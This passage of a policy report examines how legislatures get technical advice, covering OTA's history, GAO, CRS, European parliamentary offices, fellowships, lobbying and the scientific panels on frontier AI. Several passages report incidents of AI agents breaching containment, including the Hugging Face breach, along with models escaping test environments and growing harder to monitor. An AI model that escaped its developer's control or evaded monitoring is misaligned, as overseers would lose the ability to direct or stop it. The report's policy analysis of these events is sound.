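The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) conducted studies for congressional committees on the likely effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it. Ordinary members and aides could not request a study, but a committee's chair could, either personally or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start a study, as could OTA's director after consulting the board.

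According to the Office of Technology Assessment's description of its work, staff estimated how much time and money each request would take, and the board decided whether to go ahead. For a major study, staff recruited a panel of outside experts and interested parties, hired contractors for skills they lacked, and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The finished reports gave legislators options rather than recommendations.

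The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 reports and shorter papers in 23 years. By the end it had a budget of about $22 million a year and, according to the office's *The OTA Legacy*, a staff of about 200.

The law that created OTA barred it from running laboratories or test facilities. Congress never repealed that law, so it could revive the office just by funding it. But a revived OTA might not be allowed to evaluate frontier models itself, in which case it would have to interpret tests run by developers, CAISI or Britain's AISI.

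### How one study affected a law

In about 1983 Representative Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired a House Judiciary subcommittee, asked OTA to study electronic surveillance. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs also requested the study. The main federal wiretap law, which dated from 1968, protected conversations that a person could overhear, so the status of e-mail was unclear.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985) lists a 20-member advisory panel that included a retired IBM employee, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and several professors. FBI officials and civil liberties lawyers attended the same workshop. The office also sent questions to federal agencies. Of the 142 agency components that answered, 35 used or planned to use electronic surveillance technology, and six of them listed monitoring or intercepting e-mail.

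OTA identified five stages at which someone could intercept an e-mail, from the sender's terminal to the copies that the e-mail company kept. It found that existing law gave little or no protection at most of them. This breakdown was probably the most useful part for anyone drafting a bill, because a legislator could see where the law needed new clauses without understanding computer networks.

Kastenmeier released the study at a hearing on 24 October 1985, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported its main finding the next day. OTA's program manager, Fred Weingarten, told the subcommittee that separate rules for each kind of communication would go out of date almost immediately. Rules that use compute thresholds to regulate AI models also go out of date quickly.

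A year later Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, Public Law 99-508 in the Department of Justice's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)*, a collection of documents on the law's history. Congress followed some of OTA's options and not others:

| OTA's option | What Congress did in 1986 |
|---|---|
| Protect all telephone calls alike, whether wired, cellular or cordless | Protected cellular calls, but not the radio part of cordless calls until 1994 |
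| Protect data sent between computers | Protected it |
| Protect e-mail at every stage as well as first-class mail | Protected e-mail in transit, but let investigators obtain messages stored for more than 180 days without a warrant |
| Hold video surveillance to a standard at least as strict as the one for wiretaps | Left it out |

This law began in Congress rather than at OTA. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) traces the bill to a 1984 letter in which Senator Patrick Leahy asked the Attorney General whether the wiretap law covered e-mail. The sponsors introduced their bills a month before OTA published its study. AT&T, the ACLU and the Justice Department all supported the final version, so Congress would probably have passed something similar without OTA. But the committee quoted OTA's finding that protection for e-mail was "weak,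 ambiguous, or non-existent". Prosecutors and civil liberties lawyers had both taken part in OTA's work, which made the finding hard for either side to dismiss.

OTA may have had a more direct effect on Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. In 1979 it estimated the costs and benefits of vaccinating people against pneumococcal pneumonia. Congress referred to that study when it considered paying for the vaccine, according to OTA's *Update of Federal Activities Regarding the Use of Pneumococcal Vaccine* (1984), and in December 1980 it made the vaccine the first preventive treatment that Medicare covered. This is OTA's own account of its influence. Coverage had limited results, according to the same 1984 update, and only about a quarter of people over 65 may have received the vaccine by then.

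### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and promised a smaller government, starting with Congress. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the time, quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could "probably" take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Representative Ron Packard, who managed the House bill that ended OTA's funding, conceded that the office had "done a good job" but said it duplicated the work of other agencies. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

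The charge that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated other agencies' work was weak. Those agencies had some scientists, but the Congressional Research Service mainly gave quick answers, and what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly evaluated existing programs. The Senate Appropriations Committee also wanted to close OTA, but it warned that handing over OTA's functions would "substantially harm" the research service.

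Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a better case on speed. Some reports took 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said they too often came out well after Congress had made its decision. OTA could work faster on a narrow question. A House committee asked it on 3 February 1983 whether lie detectors work, and OTA published its answer, *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, that November.

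Even nine months would be too long to wait for advice on many questions about frontier AI. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it less than two months after releasing their discussion draft, so advisers had only that long to correct a definition in the draft.

The complaints about bias centered on a 1984 study of President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in general but accused staff of trying to discredit the plan. Three outside analysts reviewed the study and told OTA's director not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defense too. OTA's doubts have held up well, since the United States never built the shield Reagan had described, but that didn't win back the Republicans OTA had angered.

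An evenly divided board couldn't fully prevent such suspicions, because committee chairs requested most of the studies and always came from the majority party. Democrats controlled the House for all but OTA's last year. A chair can influence a study just by choosing the question. "How could a frontier model escape its developer's control?" and "What would a licensing rule cost American companies?" are both fair, but they lead to very different reports.

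### GAO and the Congressional Research Service

In 2019, after 17 years of doing small technology studies, GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff and planned to expand it to between 100 and 140. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that the team now has more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but doesn't fully replace OTA.

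Congress sets most of GAO's questions through laws and requests from committee leaders. A full technology assessment often takes about a year. GAO's first, a pilot that Congress ordered in 2001, led to a report on biometric border checks in November 2002. GAO also publishes two-page explainers, including one on generative AI in June 2023, and its experts advise committees directly. Dodaro (2025), then the head of GAO, told senators that the science team had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in a year, which shows demand for the advice but not what legislators did with it.

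The team is part of GAO, which is shrinking. GAO requested $860 million for fiscal 2027, 5.9% more than the year before, but expects the money to support 4.2% fewer staff. FedScoop reports that the agency has lost roughly 450 positions since the end of fiscal 2024. Science and technology is one of GAO's five priorities, which may protect the team from the worst of the cuts.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, is the adviser an aide is most likely to call. Any member or aide can ask it a question, and an answer can take from a few hours to several weeks. Its roughly 600 staff cover every subject Congress deals with, from farm policy to foreign treaties, so only a few can specialize in AI. CRS keeps individual requests confidential, which lets aides admit they don't know what a FLOP is but makes it very hard for outsiders to trace the service's influence.

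Better advisers won't help much if nobody in Congress has time to use them. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. It recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service, and adding a science adviser who would help committees recruit their own experts. It didn't evaluate reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, because Congress had spent years building up GAO instead.

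### The German and British offices

Germany's parliament has had a technology assessment office since 1990, run under contract by a research institute in Karlsruhe. Committees and party groups propose subjects, and the research committee decides what the office will study. Members from each party group oversee the work on the committee's behalf, which gives smaller parties more say than they would have had at OTA. Full studies usually take a year or more, but Transformer reports that Germany published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

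The study reached members early enough to inform their debates on AI, but its effect on binding rules is harder to see. Germany's main rules on frontier models come from the EU AI Act, which the German government, rather than its parliament, negotiated with other member states, so a parliamentary office could inform legislators without changing the outcome. In late 2023 the government argued for letting developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

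Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology dates from 1989. A board of MPs, peers and outside scientists chooses the subjects, and staff or visiting doctoral students write short briefings that outside experts review. A briefing normally takes a few months. The office published one on AI policy in January 2024, but Britain has no frontier AI law that it could have influenced.

| Adviser | Who sets the questions | Usual speed | Evidence of influence |
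|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (1972–1995) | Committee chairs, its board and its director | Nine months to two years | Congress cited its work on e-mail privacy and Medicare's vaccine coverage |
| GAO's science team | Congress by law, and committee leaders | Days for advice, about a year for a full study | Counts of consultations, but little on the results |
| CRS | Any member or aide | Hours to weeks | Hard to trace, because requests are confidential |
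| German office | The research committee, from proposals by committees and party groups | A year or more, but six months for generative AI | Early information for members, with no clear effect on AI rules |
| British office | A board of legislators and outside scientists | A few months | No frontier AI law to influence |

A legislature needs both quick answers and in-depth studies. An aide negotiating the wording of an incident-reporting clause needs an answer within days, while a committee that expects to regulate AI agents in two years can wait for a proper study.

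### Fellowships and who pays for them

Samuel Hammond of the think tank FAI told Transformer that congressional aides increasingly come to him saying, "my boss wants to do something on AI." Fellowships offer these offices technical help at little or no cost.

TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year, and has placed more than 100 since 2016. Several large foundations pay for it. The Horizon Fellowship has placed dozens of specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career staff who already work for Congress or the administration. FAI also co-sponsors a network that takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

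Critics worry that funders gain influence over legislation. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker especially concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics said the fellows would draw attention away from existing harms such as discrimination. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for a group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

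The programs reply that funders don't choose the fellows or direct their work, and that fellows answer to the office that hosts them. This addresses the most direct form of influence, but funders can still decide which subjects get fellows. If donors pay for ten specialists in biological weapons and none in labor markets, Congress will know more about biological weapons, even if every fellow is neutral. Fellows, like agency officials, may also want to please a future employer.

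Kosar thinks that even industry-funded fellowships do more good than harm, particularly if the fellows stay in government. He also asks why Congress relies on the technology industry for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Hiring its own experts wouldn't cost Congress much. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive OTA, although the final law left the money out. At $200,000 each, the same sum would pay for 30 specialists on committee staffs, without donor funding.

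State legislators have even less of this support, although they wrote the existing American frontier AI laws. Transformer counts 1,346 AI bills in 48 states this year. The California Council on Science and Technology has placed scientists in legislative offices since 2009, but most states have no comparable program.

### Lobbyists, private briefings and the new caucus

AI companies also brief legislators directly. Transformer reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on federal lobbying last year, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. The total, $48.5 million, is slightly more than OTA's final budget of about $45 million in today's money. Google and Meta lobby on many other subjects, so the total overstates spending on AI lobbying. But a company's lobbyist can meet with an aide within a day, while GAO may need a year to publish a study.

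Company briefings can still be useful. Nvidia knows more about its chips than anyone in Congress, and an aide working on compute thresholds should probably talk to its engineers. But Hammond points out that the company's views on rules for chip sales also reflect its financial interests. An aide can safely ask Nvidia how fast a chip runs, but should ask someone else whether the government should restrict its sale.

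Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing with very different speakers. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Sanders had invited senators of both parties to a private, hour-long session on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the breach of Hugging Face. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the program.

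Leaving out the companies makes sense if their lobbyists already talk to senators every week. But Hinton and Tegmark have both argued for much more caution, so a senator who attended only this session would have heard little disagreement. Two weeks earlier, Sanders had published a summary of his bill to ban superintelligence, so he was trying to persuade colleagues as well as inform them. Private briefings let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but they leave no public transcript that others could use to check the speakers' claims.

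Twenty-six representatives launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that it plans to bring in developers, independent experts and government officials. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer lead it with Republican Nathaniel Moran, and seven of the founding members are Republicans. The caucus wants to help members outside the relevant committees contribute to AI bills.

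That could fill a gap, since those members vote on the final bill but have less access to committee staff. But House caucuses can't issue subpoenas or advance bills, and they get no separate budget or staff. The caucus's members make up about 6% of the House and chose to join, so they are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The briefings will do more good if they reach members who didn't join.

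### Whether advice changes bills or votes

Most of the evidence on legislative advisers consists of citations and testimonials, but a few studies come closer to measuring an effect. In a 2018 study of one state legislature, the political scientist Adam Zelizer arranged for randomly chosen legislators to get staff briefings on particular bills. The briefings made them more likely to cosponsor those bills. Because the legislators were chosen at random, prior interest in a bill can't explain the difference.

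Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan found in 2017 that members of the US House who had employed the same senior aides at different times voted more alike than otherwise similar members. This suggests that aides influence how members vote, though aides may also look for new bosses who share their views.

These studies show that briefings and staff can affect what legislators do. Neither study tested advice on AI or measured whether better-informed legislators wrote better laws. A briefing that misstated a compute threshold by a factor of ten might attract as many cosponsors as an accurate one.

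The new caucus could study the effect of its briefings at little cost. If more offices wanted a briefing than it could serve in a week, it could choose at random which went first. Before the second group's briefing, researchers could ask both groups which existing models a proposed threshold would cover, and then compare the amendments each group offered.

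## Scientific panels that advise governments and regulators

Legislatures have advisers who answer to their members, and governments also convene panels of outside scientists, most of whom keep their jobs elsewhere. Four such panels have shaped frontier AI policy. Their roles range from writing a single report for a governor to issuing warnings that can lead a regulator to act against a developer.

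### How the four panels differ

The EU's scientific panel helps the AI Office enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission chooses up to 60 experts through an open call. The first 60 joined on 1 June 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second full edition, published in February 2026. It summarizes research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them, but does not recommend policies.

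The UN General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025 and later appointed 40 members for three-year terms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July that covers AI's benefits as well as its risks. The panel is not allowed to study military uses or tell governments what to do.

When Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to help the state develop better rules. Their working group published its final report in June 2025.

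| | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | California working group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Support enforcement of the AI Act | Summarize research on capabilities, risks and safeguards | Summarize research on opportunities, risks and impacts | Propose principles for state policy |
| Selection | Commission, after an open call | A chair and writers, with advisers nominated by governments | General Assembly | Governor |
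| Conflicts of interest | No job or contract with a provider that could affect independence; public declarations | Independent writers control the text, and companies can comment on drafts | No instructions from governments or others; company employees can serve | No rules in statute |
| Confidential company data | On request, through the Commission | No legal right | No legal right | No legal right |
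| Speed | AI Office has two weeks to handle an alert | About a year between full reports, with shorter updates | Yearly reports, with briefs in between | Nine months |
| Legal force | Alerts can lead to binding measures | None | None | None |

The EU panel's access to company data is more limited than it appears in the table. A rapporteur, a member whom officials have put in charge of a task, needs the support of a third of the panel to request documents. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If so, the Commission can demand the documents from the developer, but only the rapporteur and two other members may read them.

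The panels are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and appears on the European Commission's list of EU panel members. The UN's preliminary report cites the International AI Safety Report as evidence. A legislator should therefore not count agreement among the three as three separate opinions.

### The EU panel's qualified alert

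The EU panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. It works like this:

1. Members have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. These are the two legal grounds, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.
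2. They write up the facts and their reasons, and identify the developer. They can do this on their own initiative.
3. More than half of the panel votes for the alert. With all 60 seats filled, that means at least 31 members.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information first, in which case the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
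6. If it decides to act, it informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then seek documents from the developer, evaluate the model, or require changes, up to withdrawing the model from the market. Otherwise it closes the alert.

The AI Office must therefore consider an alert but does not have to act on it. It must give reasons when it turns down a request for company documents, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert.

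The voting rule is also poorly suited to the limits on access. If an alert depends on a developer's confidential documents, at least 28 of the 31 members who vote for it will not have read them and will have to rely on three colleagues, much as a legislator relies on a committee.

No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, doesn't mention one, though this doesn't prove that the panel has never issued one. After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel influenced enforcement less formally by contributing questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in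 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

An alert would have added little here, because the Commission was already using one of the powers that an alert can trigger. Alerts will matter more when officials are reluctant to act or haven't noticed a model. For example, they could miss a small distilled model with dangerous abilities, because its developer would not have to notify anyone if the model fell below the compute threshold.

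### From the California report to SB 53

The California group did not endorse any bill, but its report influenced Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53. Before June 2025, the bill mainly covered whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. About three weeks after the report came out, Wiener added transparency and incident reporting rules, which he said drew on the report's recommendations. In the enacted law's findings, the Legislature credits the group with "sound principles".

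| The group's proposal | What SB 53 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine compute thresholds with other measures | Uses 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Adopted, but with a measure of company size |
| Keep thresholds and the measures behind them up to date | Requires yearly advice from the technology department, but changes need a new law | Weakened |
| Have developers disclose their safety and security practices and tests | Requires published frameworks and transparency reports | Mostly adopted |
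| Have developers disclose data sources and effects after release | Requires neither | Dropped |
| Encourage outside evaluation and protect researchers who do it | Requires large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators | Mostly dropped |
| Protect whistleblowers, possibly including contractors | Protects employees whose work concerns the most serious risks | Narrowed |
| Collect incident reports from developers and others | Requires reports from developers and lets the public submit them | Adopted, with a narrow list of incidents |

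The group advised against basing thresholds on general features of a company, such as its number of employees, and revenue is a similar feature. Legislators followed the group's advice more closely by starting with compute, which the group considered the best available measure of cost but not sufficient on its own.

The group also called for a policy of "trust but verify". Legislators kept most of the proposed disclosure but removed most of the verification, including independent audits. The omission of data sources matters less because another California law already required developers to publish summaries of their training data.

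These rules had already appeared in SB 1047, which included published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and audits. The group's main contribution was probably political. Newsom had commissioned the report, so it was harder for him to reject a bill that followed it. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made her support for transparency rules more persuasive to people who shared her concerns.

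### What panels do when experts disagree

The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described deep disagreement among experts about whether people could lose control of AI with no clear way to regain it. It reported broad agreement that AI at the time wasn't capable of causing this. Some experts thought it implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

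Describing the range of expert views is honest, but a survey can also show a legislator how many experts hold each one. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of the people invited didn't reply, and expertise in AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Still, the survey shows that this worry is common among researchers, though far from universal.

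A panel can also let members record their dissent. The report's interim edition of May 2024 had a section for differing views. In it, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, praised the work but found its tone too negative. He thought some claims lacked evidence, particularly on cybersecurity. A short signed note helps an aide more than a vague compromise, because the aide can see which claims to check and who disputes them.

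The UN panel relies on consensus. Its members affirm "broad" agreement with the preliminary report but don't have to endorse every point. This let 40 people from very different countries finish a report in three months, but readers can't tell which findings some members doubted.

Climate scientists state how confident they are in their findings. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and scientists rate the strength of the evidence separately. AI panels could do the same for some claims, such as whether a current model can break into a hardened network. But so little is known about loss of control that giving a precise probability might only mislead readers.

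Some disagreements are partly about definitions. On 21 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject with a brief on the breach of Hugging Face. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. That is a much lower bar than having no clear way to regain control. The breach arguably met it, but Hugging Face ended the intrusion, so the breach doesn't refute those who thought the more extreme scenario implausible. An aide who compared the two documents without checking the definitions could conclude that the experts had changed their minds.

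### Speed and scrutiny

A yearly report on frontier AI is partly out of date when it appears. The January 2025 report was finished in early December 2024, before OpenAI announced much better results from its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note about them. Two shorter updates in October and November 2025 were a response to this problem.

The UN's AI panel planned for yearly updates from the start. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares this with cycles of six to seven years for the IPCC and three for the UN-linked biodiversity panel. Nobody at the UN has to approve the AI panel's findings. Governments review the other two panels' drafts and approve their summaries, which takes time but makes the findings harder for them to disown later.

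The UN brief came out exactly two months after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the breach, which is fast for a committee of 40. But thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports, and the panel released this one unedited so that world leaders could read it at their September meeting. Giving up some scrutiny for speed is reasonable if readers treat a brief as an early assessment. The panel can correct it in the next yearly report, which is due for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

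Slow recruitment delayed the EU panel. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission took almost nine months to appoint the members. By then, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for ten months. When the panel met in person for the first time, on 23 November 2026, its members were still deciding what to study first.

### Ties to the industry

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Some of those companies have been accused of suppressing unfavorable research by their own staff. Even without pressure from management, an employee of a developer might avoid criticizing the company's products.

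Panels have good reason to hear from company staff, because companies employ many of the best researchers and know things that outsiders don't. This is also the usual argument for making company staff members of a panel, but it is weaker there because they usually can't share their employer's secrets. The EU panel has a better arrangement, because it excludes current staff and gets company information through formal requests.

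The EU's rule on jobs and contracts applies only during a member's term, so it doesn't exclude former employees. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and their experience should help the panel ask better questions. Members must also declare other interests, and the declarations are public.

Money can also reach experts indirectly. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a donor is weaker evidence of bias than a salary, and the panel's September brief was unfavorable to OpenAI. But the resolution that created the panel was vague about its working methods, including how it would set its own rules. The IPCC has a body of member states that adopts such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

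The California group shows that a financial tie to industry doesn't determine what an adviser will recommend. Li had founded an AI company, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047. She still signed a report that called for mandatory disclosures.

### Value judgments in scientific reports

Scientists can estimate how often a model escapes its test environment, but not how many escapes a society should tolerate. Panels can mix scientific findings with political judgments even when their mandate forbids them to recommend policies. The UN brief raises the possibility that keeping AI safe is now a question of "collective security" and not only of how companies run themselves. How the agents got from one company's computers to another's is a matter of fact, but whether governments should treat such events as a collective security problem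 is a political choice.

At the UN Security Council the same week, Bengio called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Scientists are free to express such views, but diplomats who had just received the panel's brief could easily have mistaken his proposal for one of its findings.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that even the panel's definition of AI is political. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working toward "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention the people who build them. Salvaggio worries that laws based on this wording will overlook those people.

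Leaving out developers is a weakness in a definition that others may copy. But Salvaggio overstates the problem, because a law imposes its duties in other clauses. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" separately and places the duties on those developers. The panel also wrote that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment, as Salvaggio acknowledges. In its brief on Hugging Face, the panel criticizes neglected security practices and current training methods, both of which are the developer's responsibility.

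### Advice that officials can ignore

Three of the four panels have no legal force, and the AI Office can close an alert from the fourth. Such advice can still influence policy, as SB 53 shows, and medicine offers another example. Outside committees advise the US Food and Drug Administration on difficult decisions about drugs and devices. The agency doesn't have to agree, but officials often follow advice that they would otherwise have to reject in public. A study of votes from 2008 to 2015 found that the agency went against its advisers about a fifth of the time, usually to be stricter.

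Publicity therefore partly substitutes for legal force, and a duty to reply would make publicity more effective. When the US National Transportation Safety Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The EU could require the same of the AI Office when it closes an alert, with any trade secrets left out of the reply.

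The FRONTIER Act would create expert panels with a narrower job, advising on granting and revoking the licenses of IVOs, the private auditors for the largest developers. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives would require the Under Secretary of Commerce to write procedures for forming these panels, which would focus on specific catastrophic risks.

Panels of outside experts are a sensible way to review license applications. A new office with few staff may not know whether an applicant's tests for biological weapons risk are any good, but three or four biologists with the right background could probably tell. Panels would be even more useful for revocations. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if new technology made an IVO's methods obsolete, and only people who follow the research closely can judge that.

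The bill leaves almost everything else about the panels open, including their size and who may serve. It requires IVOs to prove their independence from the AI industry but sets no such test for the experts who advise on their licenses. The general federal law on advisory committees would probably fill some gaps, since it requires balanced membership and mostly open meetings. That law would not stop an expert who works for one IVO from advising on a competitor's license, although federal ethics rules might.

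The Under Secretary could settle these points in the licensing regulations. The EU's rules on declarations of interest would be a good model. The regulations should also give panel members access to an applicant's full plan, since a license decision could otherwise rest on the applicant's own summary. If the Under Secretary licensed an IVO against a panel's advice, a published explanation would let Congress judge the decision without repeating the technical review.
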